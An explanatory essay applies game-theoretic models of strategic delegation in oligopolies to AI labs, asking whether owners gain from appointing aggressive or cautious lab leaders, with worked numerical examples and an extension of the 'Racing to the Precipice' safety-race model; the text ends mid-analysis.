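# Strategic delegation in AI races: whether owners gain by choosing aggressive or cautious lab leaders

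## How an owner can gain from a manager with different aims

Strategic delegation means handing decisions to an agent whose aims differ from one's own, to influence how rivals act. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Economists have applied it mainly to oligopolies, markets with only a few sellers. Managers of competing firms plan around the person they face, so shareholders who want profit may earn more by hiring a manager with somewhat different aims, if competitors then behave in a way that suits the shareholders better.

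A similar question arises for AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. There are few of them, they watch each other closely, and each lab's leader has a large say in how fast it develops new systems and how much effort it puts into making them safe. The owner is whoever appoints that leader and bears the result, whether shareholders, investors or a board. An aggressive leader will take more risk or spend more to be first than the owner would, while a cautious one will give up more speed for safety. Whether an owner could gain by appointing either kind, rather than someone who shares the owner's view, depends on how rival labs would respond. Economists worked out the reasoning for ordinary firms that sell goods, where it is easier to follow.

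### An agent the other side cannot talk round

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described delegation as a move a player can make in a game, like a threat or a promise. Much of the book concerns how the freedom to change one's mind can be a handicap. A business that might relent if a debtor pleaded with it can pass the debt to a collection agency, so that the debtor can no longer plead with the business. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a motorist who settles a claim out of court, because the company has a reputation to protect in later accidents. A government can conspicuously put a military commander of known motivation in charge, so that an enemy expects a response the government itself might shrink from. In the same passage, Schelling wrote that "it may also be rational for a player to select irrational partners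 or agents".

He illustrated the point with a small game between two players, Row and Column. Column moves first and picks I or II. Row sees the choice and answers with i or ii. The table shows what each player receives, and what an outside agent would receive if Row let the agent make the second move.

| | Column picks I | Column picks II |
|---|---|---|
| Answer i | Row 5, Column 3, agent 2 | Row 0, Column 2, agent 1 |
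| Answer ii | Row 0, Column 4, agent 1 | Row 1, Column 5, agent 0 |

Without the agent, Row would answer I with i, to get 5 instead of 0, and II with ii, to get 1 instead of 0. Column foresees this and picks II, which gives it 5 instead of 3, so Row gets 1. The agent prefers i whatever Column does. If Row lets the agent move in its place, Column picks I, which gives it 3 instead of 2, and Row gets 5. Even if Row must pay the agent's 2 out of that 5, Row keeps 3, which is more than the 1 it gets without the agent.

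Row would be foolish to answer II with i, because Row gets nothing by doing so. An agent who would do it is useful to Row because Column then avoids II, and the agent never has to play i. This works only if Row cannot take the decision back. If Row could step in after Column had picked II, Row would play ii, and Column, knowing this, would pick II as before. Column must also know about the handover before choosing. A choice that rivals can see and that cannot easily be undone before they respond is called a commitment.

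Schelling also warned that both sides may be able to use this tactic, and that if each commits to a position the other cannot accept, they reach a stalemate that neither wanted. Economists later found a similar problem in ordinary product markets.

### Two owners, two managers

Three papers of the 1980s turned the idea into a theory of the firm. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) sets out the version that is easiest to compute. Two firms compete, each with an owner who cares only about profit and a manager who makes the day-to-day decisions. The owners first decide, at the same time, what their managers' pay will reward. The managers then compete in the market, each knowing how the other is paid. To solve the game, one works backwards from what the managers would do under every possible pair of contracts to which contracts the owners would therefore choose.

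A contract puts a weight A on profit and 1 − A on sales, where sales means revenue. The manager therefore tries to maximise

A × profit + (1 − A) × sales.

With A = 1, the manager cares only about profit. A value below 1 also rewards revenue, so the manager pushes for more sales. A value above 1 penalises revenue, so the manager prefers to sell less at a higher margin. Since profit is revenue minus cost, the expression simplifies to revenue − A × cost, and the manager acts as though each unit cost A times its true cost. With A = 0.4 and a true cost of 10, the manager acts as though each unit cost 4 to make.

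John Vickers had published a model of this kind in 1985. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) gives his manager's aims as profit plus a bonus on every unit of output. With a constant unit cost, the two approaches are equivalent. In the example just given, a weight of 0.4 has the same effect as a bonus of 6 per unit, because the manager ignores 6 of each unit's cost.

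The owner does not pay extra for a manager with different aims. In Fershtman and Judd's model, the owner adds or subtracts a fixed sum so that the manager expects to earn only what he could earn elsewhere. The result is the same if many would-be managers propose contracts and the shareholders pick the one they like best. This case is relevant to AI labs, whose founders often present themselves and their plans to investors.

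The most important assumption is that each manager knows the other's incentives. Fershtman and Judd defend it by arguing that firms rarely rewrite managers' incentive contracts, that managers who meet repeatedly will learn each other's incentives, and that every owner in the model wants the contract to be known. If the contract were secret, a rival could not react to it.

Real owners rarely write a numerical weight such as 0.4 into a manager's contract, and they do not need to. Fershtman and Judd note in their conclusion that if a firm would gain from its rivals cutting their advertising, its owner could write an incentive to advertise aggressively into a contract or achieve the same effect by "hiring agents who are known to be inclined to aggressively advertise". A board's choice of chief executive would serve the same purpose as the contract.

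### When firms compete in quantities

In the first kind of market, known as Cournot competition, each manager decides how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total output. Suppose the price equals 40 minus the two firms' total output and each unit costs 10 to make. The figures that follow apply Fershtman and Judd's model to these round numbers and do not appear in their paper.

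A manager with weight A, facing a rival who produces q, does best to produce (40 − q − 10A) / 2, which falls as the rival produces more. Solving the two managers' equations together gives the results below.

| Weight on profit | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both A = 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Firm 1 at 0.4, firm 2 at 1 | 14 | 8 | 18 | 112 | 64 |
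| Both A = 0.4 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 72 | 72 |

The second row shows the gain from delegation. Firm 1's owner wants only profit, but earns 112 by telling the manager to pursue something else, compared with 100 under a profit-minded manager. The gain comes entirely from firm 2's response. Firm 2's manager expects the hard-selling manager at firm 1 to produce 14 units, so his best choice is to cut output from 10 to 8. If firm 2 had kept producing 10, firm 1's output of 14 would have pushed the price down to 16 and left firm 1 with a profit of 84.

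Simply announcing that the firm will produce 14 would not work, because nobody would believe the owner. If firm 2 did cut back to 8, an owner making the decision personally would be tempted to produce 11, since that would bring in 121. Firm 2's manager would foresee this, expect less than 14, and produce more than 8. Continuing this reasoning leads both firms back to 10. A manager with A = 0.4 would not be tempted to produce 11, because 14 is the output that manager prefers when the rival produces 8.

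The owner can also gain from a less extreme manager. A weight of 0.85 leads firm 1 to produce 11 units and firm 2 to produce 9.5. If firm 2 had stayed at 10, the extra unit would have lowered firm 1's profit only from 100 to 99. Because firm 2 cuts its output by half a unit, the price rises by 0.50 on all 11 units and firm 1 earns 104.50. Near the owner's own best choice, a small increase in output barely lowers profit, and the rival's resulting cut raises it by more. Fershtman and Judd prove in general that the direct loss from tilting the manager's aims is zero at the margin when A = 1, so the owner gains from some tilt whenever the rival reacts.

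Firm 2's owner can choose a contract too. If firm 1's owner has chosen a weight of 0.4, firm 2's owner earns 64 by keeping a profit-minded manager (a weight of 1) and 72 by also choosing 0.4. If firm 1's owner has stayed at 1, firm 2's owner earns 100 by doing the same and 112 by moving to 0.4. Of these two contracts, 0.4 is better whatever the other owner does, so both choose it and each earns 72 instead of 100. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen otherwise. Against a profit-minded rival the most profitable weight is 0.25, which earns 112.50, but against a rival at 0.4 it is 0.4, so neither owner gains by switching alone to any other weight.

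Buyers gain from the owners' problem because the price falls from 20 to 16. Fershtman and Judd add that when the two firms' costs differ, the lower-cost firm expands relatively more, which makes the industry more efficient. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, reached the same conclusion without relying on particular numbers, finding that firms that compete in quantities and delegate in this way end up closer to perfect competition than firms whose managers maximise profit.

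If demand and costs were certain, the owners could avoid the trap by fixing output directly. Each could order its manager to produce 10, and the two orders would also be an equilibrium, since neither manager could be provoked into reacting. Fershtman and Judd accept this, and agree that the owners would probably prefer it, but they reply that owners do face uncertainty. An owner who cannot foresee next year's market wants a manager who will respond to it, and a fixed order rules that out. Once the manager has discretion, the manager's aims matter again, and each owner is again tempted to tilt them. Boards of AI labs are surely in this position, since nobody can say much in advance about what the next system will cost or be able to do.

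Uncertainty also limits how far owners tilt their managers' incentives away from profit. If each firm's unit cost averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and the two firms' costs varied independently, the equilibrium weight on profit in the example would rise from 0.40 to about 0.47. When the costs move together, as they do if both firms buy the same input, the tilt is somewhat larger than when they vary independently.

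The number of competitors matters much more. A monopolist has no rival to influence and wants a manager who maximises profit. Fershtman and Judd show that the tilt also disappears as the number of firms grows. With the demand and cost figures used above, the equilibrium weight on profit is 0.4 with two firms, about 0.73 with ten and about 0.97 with a hundred. Strategic delegation therefore matters in industries with a few firms that are large enough to influence each other's decisions, which describes the leading AI labs reasonably well.

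### When firms compete in prices

The advice changes if managers set prices. Suppose the two firms sell similar but not identical products, and the number of units each sells is 10 minus its own price plus its rival's price. Unit cost is again 10. A manager with weight A, facing a rival who charges p, does best by charging (10 + p + 10A) / 2, and so charges more when the rival does.

| Weight on profit | Price of firm 1 | Price of firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
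|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both A = 1 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Firm 1 at 2, firm 2 at 1 | 26.67 | 23.33 | 111 | 178 |
| Both A = 2 | 30 | 30 | 200 | 200 |

These figures are again calculated from the Fershtman and Judd set-up, but for a limiting case. In the paper, a firm's own price affects its sales more than its rival's price does, while here the two effects are equal. The paper's formula for the equilibrium weight still gives 2. But because the effects are equal, the two firms together always sell 20 units, however high prices go, so the gains in the table are larger than one would expect in a market where buyers can choose not to buy.

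An owner who chooses A = 2 hires a soft competitor, a manager who sets prices as if each unit cost 20. This would be a poor decision if firm 2 kept its price at 20, because firm 1 would sell only 3.33 units at 26.67 and earn about 56. But firm 2's manager sees that firm 1 will not undercut him and raises his price to 23.33, so firm 1 recovers some customers and earns 111.

If only firm 1 hires a soft manager, firm 2 earns 178 and firm 1 earns 111, so each owner would rather the other were the one to do it. But hiring a soft manager raises an owner's profit whatever the rival does. If the rival chooses A = 1, an owner earns 111 with A = 2 and 100 with A = 1. If the rival chooses A = 2, the owner earns 200 with A = 2 and 178 with A = 1. Both owners therefore hire soft managers and double their profit, so there is no prisoner's dilemma between them, and customers lose. Sklivas found that price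 competition with delegation looks more like collusion than ordinary price competition does, although the owners never need to speak to each other. Neither owner has a reason to switch to fixed orders, since both earn more with the tilted contracts. For this reason, Fershtman and Judd think their theory may suit price-setting industries better than quantity-setting ones.

### What decides the direction

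An owner should hire an aggressive manager when firms compete on output and a restrained one when they compete on price. This holds even if the owner's goal and the kind of contract are the same, because the rival's manager responds differently in the two markets. If firm 1 raises its output, firm 2 reduces its own. If firm 1 cuts its price, firm 2 cuts its price too.

Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer named these two patterns in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, and economists still use their terms. Actions are strategic substitutes when more by one side makes the other want to do less, and strategic complements when it makes the other want to do more. They are substitutes if an aggressive move by one firm lowers the other firm's marginal profit, meaning the extra profit the other firm would make from pushing a little harder itself, and complements if the move raises it.

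When actions are substitutes, an owner gains from a manager who is more aggressive than the owner, because rivals respond by acting less aggressively. When actions are complements, an owner gains from a less aggressive manager, because rivals then become less aggressive too. Fershtman and Judd state more broadly that an owner will shift a manager's aims in whatever direction leads opposing managers to change their behaviour to the owner's benefit.

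Bulow and colleagues show that quantity competition and price competition can each produce either substitutes or complements. Price competition produces complements when demand is linear, as in the second example above. Quantity competition can also produce complements if demand has constant elasticity, which means that a one per cent rise in price always reduces sales by the same percentage. To decide which manager to hire, an owner therefore needs to know how the rival's best choice changes in response to the owner's firm, not just whether the firms choose prices or quantities. That response depends on details of the market that may be hard to observe.

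Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, qualified the sharp contrast between the two markets by letting owners reward or penalise a manager for the rival's profit as well as reward him for his own firm's. In their market, each firm sells 1 minus its own price plus a fraction of its rival's price, with no production costs. If that fraction is one half, ordinary profit-maximising managers would charge about 0.67 when they compete in prices and 0.80 when they compete in quantities. With delegation, the price is 0.75 under both kinds of competition, but owners still give their managers opposite incentives. Owners of price-setting firms put a weight of one third on the rival's profit, so that their managers compete less aggressively, while owners of quantity-setting firms put a weight of minus one fifth on it, so that theirs compete more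 aggressively.

Miller and Pazgal also found that whether an owner wants an aggressive or a restrained manager depends on whether the opposing manager sets a price or a quantity, not on what the owner's own manager sets. Two competitors could therefore have good reason to hire opposite kinds of managers. Fershtman and Judd describe such a case, in which one firm sets its price while the other, for technical reasons, has to fix its quantity. The first owner rewards its manager for overproducing, to make the rival cut back. The second pays its manager to keep prices high, hoping the first firm will do the same.

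Fershtman and Judd argue that if managers bargained and shared the gains from a deal instead of competing, an owner would still want to shape their manager's aims beforehand. A manager who loses little when talks fail can hold out for better terms.

### From product markets to an AI race

An AI race is a contest in which each lab chooses between speed and safety while all of them share the risk. Time and money that a lab spends on testing and safeguards can't be used to get ahead. The first lab to finish expects to take most of the reward, but if its system causes a disaster, the harm also reaches the losing labs, their owners and everyone else. Models of such races usually represent a lab's choice as a safety level, the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. A lab raises its safety level by giving up speed.

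Owners and leaders can be added to this race in the same way as to a market. Each owner appoints a leader, the leaders learn who they are up against, and each then decides how much speed to trade for safety. No published model appears to combine strategic delegation with an AI race, so applying the oligopoly results to AI labs requires inference. The first step in that inference is fairly safe: an owner gains if the rival lab slows down and takes more care, because the owner's lab is then more likely to win, and a rival that wins anyway is less likely to cause a disaster.

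It is uncertain which kind of leader would bring this about. If rival leaders who see a lab speeding up conclude that they can no longer catch it and that cutting corners is not worth the danger, speed is a strategic substitute, as output was in the first example, and an owner could gain from an aggressive leader. If they instead cut their own safety work to keep up, speed is a strategic complement, and an owner could gain from a cautious leader whose restraint gives the others room to slow down. Both cases might even apply to the same two labs at different times, for instance if a rival cuts safety work when it is close behind but gives up when it is far behind.

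The shared risk changes the stakes for both the public and the owners. In the quantity example, the owners' mutual escalation cost them 28 each and gave buyers a lower price. When labs escalate, the public may get useful technology sooner, but it also bears part of a greater danger and has no seat on the boards that choose the leaders. Owners can also lose everything if they choose a reckless lab leader, whereas a manufacturer that hires a sales-minded manager may lose only some profit.

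That second difference should make owners more careful about how far a leader's views depart from their own, but it does not remove the reason to choose a leader who differs. A leader who is only slightly more aggressive or more cautious than the owner does the owner almost no direct harm, for the same reason that the eleventh unit of output barely reduced firm 1's profit, and the rival's reaction could still benefit the owner. So long as rivals do react and small changes in speed lead to small changes in risk, an owner who thinks only about the race has some reason to prefer a leader whose views differ slightly from the owner's.

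## The view that owners gain from an aggressive leader

An owner has reason to choose an aggressive leader if rival labs cut back when they expect a competitor to press on regardless, as firm 2 did in the quantity example. Economists studying ordinary industries have described two situations in which rivals would cut back, one where firms build capacity for a market of limited size and one where they race for a discovery that rewards only the first to make it.

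### Building so much that rivals build less

Computing capacity is an AI lab's closest equivalent to output in the quantity example. Labs need specialised chips, data centres and electricity to train new systems and serve customers, and they have to arrange these before they know what the capacity will earn. If several labs build a lot of capacity, the price each can charge for the use of its systems falls, so a chief executive who expects a rival to overbuild has reason to order less.

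Economists already interpret quantity competition this way in other industries. Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, treats a car maker's output as a commitment to a level of capacity, with price competition perhaps following later. He notes that if only one owner can shift a manager's aims, that manager in effect moves first and the rival has to adjust. A lab's board might get this advantage by appointing a chief executive who has argued for years that the lab with the most computing power will win. Rivals would then expect large orders for computing power and plan smaller data centres. The board might want to reduce its orders once rivals had cut back, but this leader would not.

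This works only if rivals learn about the leader before they sign their own contracts, because afterwards they have little capacity left to cut. The orders must also be hard to cancel, or rivals will wait to see whether the lab goes through with them. Finally, capacity must be a strategic substitute, as output was in the quantity example.

Scarce chips or power would help the aggressive lab more directly. If suppliers cannot expand quickly, every chip it buys is one its rivals can't have, whether or not they feel intimidated. But an owner doesn't need an aggressive leader to buy early, and heavy buying raises chip prices for the buyer too. If suppliers can expand easily, the aggressive lab has to rely on rivals' fear of a crowded market.

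The argument is less certain in a market where the largest supplier takes most of the customers. Second place is worth little there, so a lab that is far behind may stop building. A lab that is close behind may instead decide it has to match every order, which makes capacity a strategic complement rather than a substitute. A board considering an aggressive builder would therefore need to know how far behind its rivals are, as well as whether chips are short.

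Ritz found that owners in some industries reward size. General Motors and Ford both based executives' bonuses partly on market share, according to their 2004 reports to shareholders, and the banks Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch said they considered it when setting pay. Merrill Lynch described the same pay programme as a way of maximising shareholder value. Ritz calls this evidence suggestive but selective, and it does not show whether the firms were trying to influence rivals. The car makers also discounted to win sales, and General Motors' discounts averaged $7,032 a vehicle in June 2005.

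Ritz's model adds a less obvious advantage. Pay based on market share makes a manager more aggressive and also less responsive to rivals, so the other owner gains less from having an aggressive manager. Ritz finds that the owners are still in a prisoner's dilemma, but a milder one than with pay based on sales.

Taken to its limit, this reasoning suggests appointing a leader who would build the same amount whatever rivals did. In the quantity example, if one firm were certain to produce 15 units, its rival's owner could do no better than hire an ordinary profit-minded manager, who would produce 7.5. But if both owners appointed leaders certain to produce 15, the price would fall to the unit cost of 10 and neither firm would make a profit.

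### Discouraging a rival in a research race

Labs also compete to make discoveries, and in these races a rival retreats because it expects to lose. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, modelled races in which progress depends partly on luck and each competitor reacts to the other as the race goes on. They found that the competitor in front makes more effort than the one behind, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reached a similar result for a patent race with two stages. The firm ahead does more research, and if the other catches up, both work harder.

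An extra month of research is worth less to a firm that will probably lose anyway. An owner might therefore want a leader who spends more at the start than the immediate prospects justify, to open a gap that discourages rivals. The timing matters because in Harris and Vickers (1985), *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, the eventual winner often behaves exactly as though it had no rival, and competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all.

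Under some conditions a tiny lead is enough to make a rival drop out. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues modeled two firms, one of which started slightly earlier. Each pays a fixed cost for every period of research, and its chance of making the discovery grows with experience. The prize would cover one firm's research but not both firms', so if both carry on to the end, both should expect a loss.

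Early on, either firm would lose money by staying in against a rival that never quits. As the firms gain experience, the one that started first will be the first to reach a point where it can expect to break even against such a rival. After that, it has no reason to stop, and the firm behind can expect only losses. The second firm can work this out at the beginning, so it drops out immediately. If it stayed, it might still make the discovery first, but the chance is too small to justify the cost.

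The result depends on the firm behind being unable to overtake. When Fudenberg and colleagues split the research into two stages, a firm with less experience can jump ahead by completing the first stage early, so the firm behind may keep going. It may also keep going if firms learn about each other's efforts only after a delay, because it can catch up before the other responds. Firms that are nearly level then compete hard, and one drops out only when the other is well ahead. AI research seems closer to this case, since labs keep much of their work secret and a new method can change who is in front.

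Fudenberg and colleagues assume that a firm cannot bind itself to continue "no matter what", because a threat to carry on at a loss is not believable when the firm can stop at any time. If a firm could bind itself, they note, the firm with less experience might stay in the race while the firm ahead dropped out. A lab leader who would never stop, and whom the owner could not easily remove, might make such a threat believable.

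Suppose the prize is worth 100 and staying to the end costs each lab 60. A lab alone in the race earns 40, while two evenly matched labs each win half the time and lose 10 on average. If a lab's rivals know that its leader will never stop, their best choice is to leave and lose nothing, and the lab's owner earns 40. But if two owners both appoint such leaders, each loses 10 on average.

Unlike in the quantity example, an owner's best choice here depends on what the other owner does, and an owner should not appoint a leader who will never stop if a rival already has one. The owner who appoints first has the advantage. If two boards choose at the same time, each hoping the other will pick a more cautious leader, they can end up in the race both wanted to avoid.

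Harris and Vickers found that competitors' efforts rise as the gap between them closes. If this holds for AI labs, an aggressive leader who helps a trailing lab catch up will make the lab in front work harder. The discouragement argument therefore applies better to a lab that is already ahead than to one trying to catch up, unless rivals believe the trailing lab's leader will never give up.

### Managers who decide how much research to do

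Some economists have added research to the delegation model. In Zhang and Zhang (1997), *R&D in a strategic delegation game*, two owners each choose how much to reward a manager for sales as well as profit. The managers then choose how much to invest in research that lowers production costs, and finally how much to produce. Some of the benefit of each firm's research leaks to the other firm, which economists call a spillover.

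Zhang and Zhang found that when spillovers are small, owners push their managers towards sales, and the firms do more research, produce more and charge less than firms run by their owners. When spillovers are large, owners penalise sales, and research falls. They concluded that delegation lowers profits whatever the size of the spillovers.

That last conclusion puzzled Kopel and Riegler (2006), who checked the model in *R&D in a strategic delegation game revisited*, found the derivations wrong, and gave counterexamples to the main propositions. Zhao and Zhang (2015), in *Ambiguity between Pirate Incentive and Collective Desirability within Semi-delegation Pattern*, trace the mistake to the conditions that describe each owner's best contract. Kopel and Riegler (2008) published a corrected analysis in *Delegation in an R&D Game with Spillovers*.

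The corrected results still support part of the case for an aggressive leader. When research does not leak between firms, both owners choose to delegate, and the firms do more research, produce more and earn less than if the owners had run them. The same happens when initial production costs are high, whether or not research leaks. But when research leaks and these costs are low, owners sometimes discourage their managers from being aggressive, and the firms then do less research and earn more.

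For an AI lab, it therefore matters how much research leaks to rivals. If rivals can soon copy a new training method, because researchers change jobs or the method is easy to work out from the finished system, a leader who spends heavily on research is partly paying for the rivals' progress. Kopel and Riegler also find that society gains from the extra research in the aggressive case and loses in the restrained one. However, they count cheaper goods and firms' profits, not danger, and the ranking could reverse if the technology becomes more dangerous as labs hurry.

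Owners may also choose to keep control of research. Zhao and Zhang study firms whose owners set the research budget and leave only prices to managers. They mention Microsoft, where Bill Gates dominated strategic decisions when he was its main owner. A board that controlled the pace of research could still appoint an aggressive chief executive, but rivals would learn less about the lab's research from the appointment.

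### Leaders who are too optimistic

Englmaier (2004), in *The Effects of Preference Characteristics and Overconfidence on Economic Incentives*, offers Steve Ballmer's appointment as head of Microsoft in 2000 as an example of a manager's personality serving the same purpose as an incentive contract. Microsoft was fighting an antitrust case while the free operating system Linux was gaining users. The courts could have objected to a contract that openly rewarded an executive for fighting competitors, but they could hardly object to Ballmer's personality. An AI lab that has promised to be careful is in a similar position, since its board might not want to put a reward for racing in writing.

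Englmaier (2010), in *Managerial optimism and investment choice*, argues that firms competing on quantity want over-optimistic managers, because a manager who overestimates the market's profitability will invest more in research. Hiring such a manager acts as a commitment, since the rival sees what the manager is like and expects a tougher competitor. Li, Zhou and Li (2019), in *Managerial overconfidence, overinvestment, and R&D spillover*, added research leakage between firms and found that all of the firms hire over-optimistic managers but benefit only if enough research leaks. Below that level, each owner acts in their own interest, but both end up worse off.

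In *Biased Managers as Strategic Commitment*, Englmaier and Reisinger (2014) find that owners hire aggressive managers whether firms compete on quantity or price, whereas in the classic models the result reverses between the two. Their result is sensitive to assumptions about what owners and managers believe about demand. Under different assumptions, Choi (2025), in *Biased Managers and Endogenous Delegation*, finds price-setting markets in which only one of the firms delegates.

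Optimism does not always make a manager race, either. In Englmaier (2010), *Commitment in R&D Tournaments via Strategic Delegation to Overoptimistic Managers*, two firms invest in cutting their costs, with results that depend partly on luck, and the firm with the lower cost wins the whole market. Each manager benefits personally from winning. An over-optimistic manager believes that customers prefer his firm's product and assumes that the other manager knows it too. He therefore thinks the contest is uneven, and because extra effort is most useful in an even contest, he puts in less.

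Owners prefer an optimistic manager because a realistic one, who cares about winning but not about what it costs, would spend more on research than they want. Both owners therefore hire optimists and both firms spend less, which resembles collusion even though the owners make no agreement. In the model, each manager's effort depends only on his own optimism, so an owner gains from his own firm's savings and not from any change in the rival's behaviour.

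A board therefore needs to know what a candidate is optimistic about. A chief executive who believes the next system will be extremely valuable may spend more to get it first, but one who believes the lab is already two years ahead may slow down and test more carefully, and so would not be the aggressive leader this view recommends. Englmaier's thesis also describes a model by Krähmer in which people who think highly of their own ability try harder, because ability makes effort more productive.

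### Adding a disaster that everyone shares

Owners in several of these models still face the prisoner's dilemma from the quantity example. Kyle and Wang find the same result for investment funds, according to Englmaier's thesis. Hiring an overconfident trader helps one fund, but when competing funds all do it, they earn less than they would with ordinary traders.

In *Organizational Design and the Intensity of Rivalry* (Vroom, 2006), owners choose their firm's internal structure as well as a manager's pay. Two identical firms may then choose differently, one with an aggressive pay scheme and the other with a soft one, and together earn nearly as much as a monopolist could. The aggressive firm also splits production from marketing, and the production side charges the marketing side more than its costs, which holds back sales. This result depends on a conflict over prices inside the firm, and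 it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be in an AI lab.

None of these models includes a disaster that harms both firms, so the worst outcome of a rival's research is that the rival wins. The quantity example can show what a shared disaster would change if output stands for computing capacity. Suppose that each unit either lab builds adds 3 to each owner's expected harm, so that 20 units in total would bring it to 60. Leaders who share their owner's aims now take this harm into account, and each owner can appoint a more aggressive leader instead. The figures below are calculated for this example and do not come from a published model.

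| Leaders | Capacity of lab 1 | Capacity of lab 2 | Owner 1, after harm | Owner 2, after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both share their owner's aims | 9 | 9 | 54 | 54 |
| Only lab 1's is aggressive | 15 | 6 | 72 | −9 |
| Both are aggressive | 11.4 | 11.4 | 14 | 14 |

In this example, the risk of disaster makes aggressive leaders more attractive to owners. The owner of lab 1 gains 18 by being the only one to appoint such a leader, compared with 12.50 when there is no risk of disaster. Lab 2 responds by building less capacity, which now benefits lab 1's owner more because that capacity would have added to the risk as well as the competition. Total capacity still rises from 18 to 21, so everyone faces more risk.

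The danger of disaster also makes it matter more whether rivals yield. If lab 2 ignored the new leader and kept its capacity at 9, owner 1 would end up with 18 instead of 54. If both owners appoint aggressive leaders, each loses about 40 compared with both choosing leaders who share their aims. Without the disaster, each would lose 28. The models in this section mostly assume that rivals yield or derive it from assumptions about the market.

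In the example, every unit of capacity is equally dangerous no matter who builds it, which favors the aggressive leader. A leader who will do anything to be first is likely to cut testing too. If that raised the expected harm from each of lab 1's own units from 3 to 4.2, owner 1's gain of 18 would disappear, even if lab 2 retreated as before. An owner could therefore gain by appointing a leader who builds fast but keeps up safety work, even where a leader who builds fast and neglects safety would bring no gain.

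This calculation assumes that the owner bears the harm. Shareholders normally risk no more than what they paid for their shares, so if an AI system caused enormous damage, most of the loss would fall on other people. If the owners in the example bore only a third of the harm, the same cut in testing would still leave owner 1 about 8 better off than with a leader who shared the owner's aims. The damage to everyone else would be just as large, but the owner's calculation would not include it.

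That protection has limits. A disaster that killed a large part of the population would not spare the owner, although even then the owner might count only their own loss. Large investors who hold shares across the whole economy would also lose money on their other holdings in a disaster. If they owned stakes in several competing labs, they would gain little from one lab's leader frightening the others into retreat, because their stakes in those labs would lose value.

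## The view that owners gain from a cautious leader

An owner has reason to choose a cautious leader if rival labs take more care when a competitor does, much as the price-setting firms followed each other's price changes. In the best-known model of an AI race, the rival responds to aggression by cutting safety, so the owner does better with a cautious leader, the opposite of the capacity example.

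### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level.

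A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and with an enmity of 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, which would mean that a team preferred a disaster to a rival's success.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the truth for AI, because organisations know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. Suppose that all n teams choose the same safety level s, so that each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

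- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win replaces a rival's success, worth s × (1 − e) to the team on average, with an attempt of its own worth s. The gain is s × e per extra win, or ε × s × e / μ in total.
- The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n.

No team wants to change its safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

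s = μ / (e × n),

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses 0.5. Half of all races end in disaster, and each team gets 0.25, because it wins half the time and half of its wins are safe. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 0.8.

A larger μ makes the race safer, because differences in capability then decide most races and teams gain little by cutting corners. More information makes this two-team race more dangerous. If each team knows its own capability, or both teams' capabilities, the probability of disaster rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. Weak teams that know they are weak take risks to compensate, and a team that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front.

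### Adding owners and leaders

In the paper, each team sets its own safety level. The table gives the results of solving an extended game, not in the paper, in which two owners, each with an enmity of 1, appoint leaders to set safety levels for them. The leaders know each other's attitudes but nobody's capability, and μ is 1.

| Leaders | Safety of lab 1 | Safety of lab 2 | Lab 1 wins | Owner 1 gets | Owner 2 gets | Probability of disaster |
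|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both share their owner's aims | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Lab 1's always chooses full safety | 1.00 | 0.82 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Lab 1's has an enmity of 2 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 63% | 0.185 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Both have an enmity of 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the second row, lab 1 wins only if its capability exceeds lab 2's by more than the difference between their safety levels. If lab 2 chooses safety level s, this happens with probability s²/2. Lab 2's owner therefore gets s × (1 − s²/2), which is largest when s is the square root of two thirds, or about 0.82. Lab 1 then wins only a third of the races, but all of its wins are safe, so its owner gets 0.33 instead of 0.25.

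Lab 2 raises its safety from 0.50 to 0.82 for two reasons. If it stayed at 0.50 against a lab at full safety, it would win seven races in eight, and a safer system would benefit it in each. Lowering its safety further would also win it few additional races, because few would be close. Safety levels are therefore strategic complements in this game.

Lab 2 also responds when lab 1 lowers its safety level, though more weakly. When lab 1 chooses a level below 0.5, lab 2's best level is (1 + lab 1's level)/3. If lab 1 drops to 0.2, lab 2 drops to 0.4, and if lab 1 takes no precautions, lab 2 still chooses 0.33.

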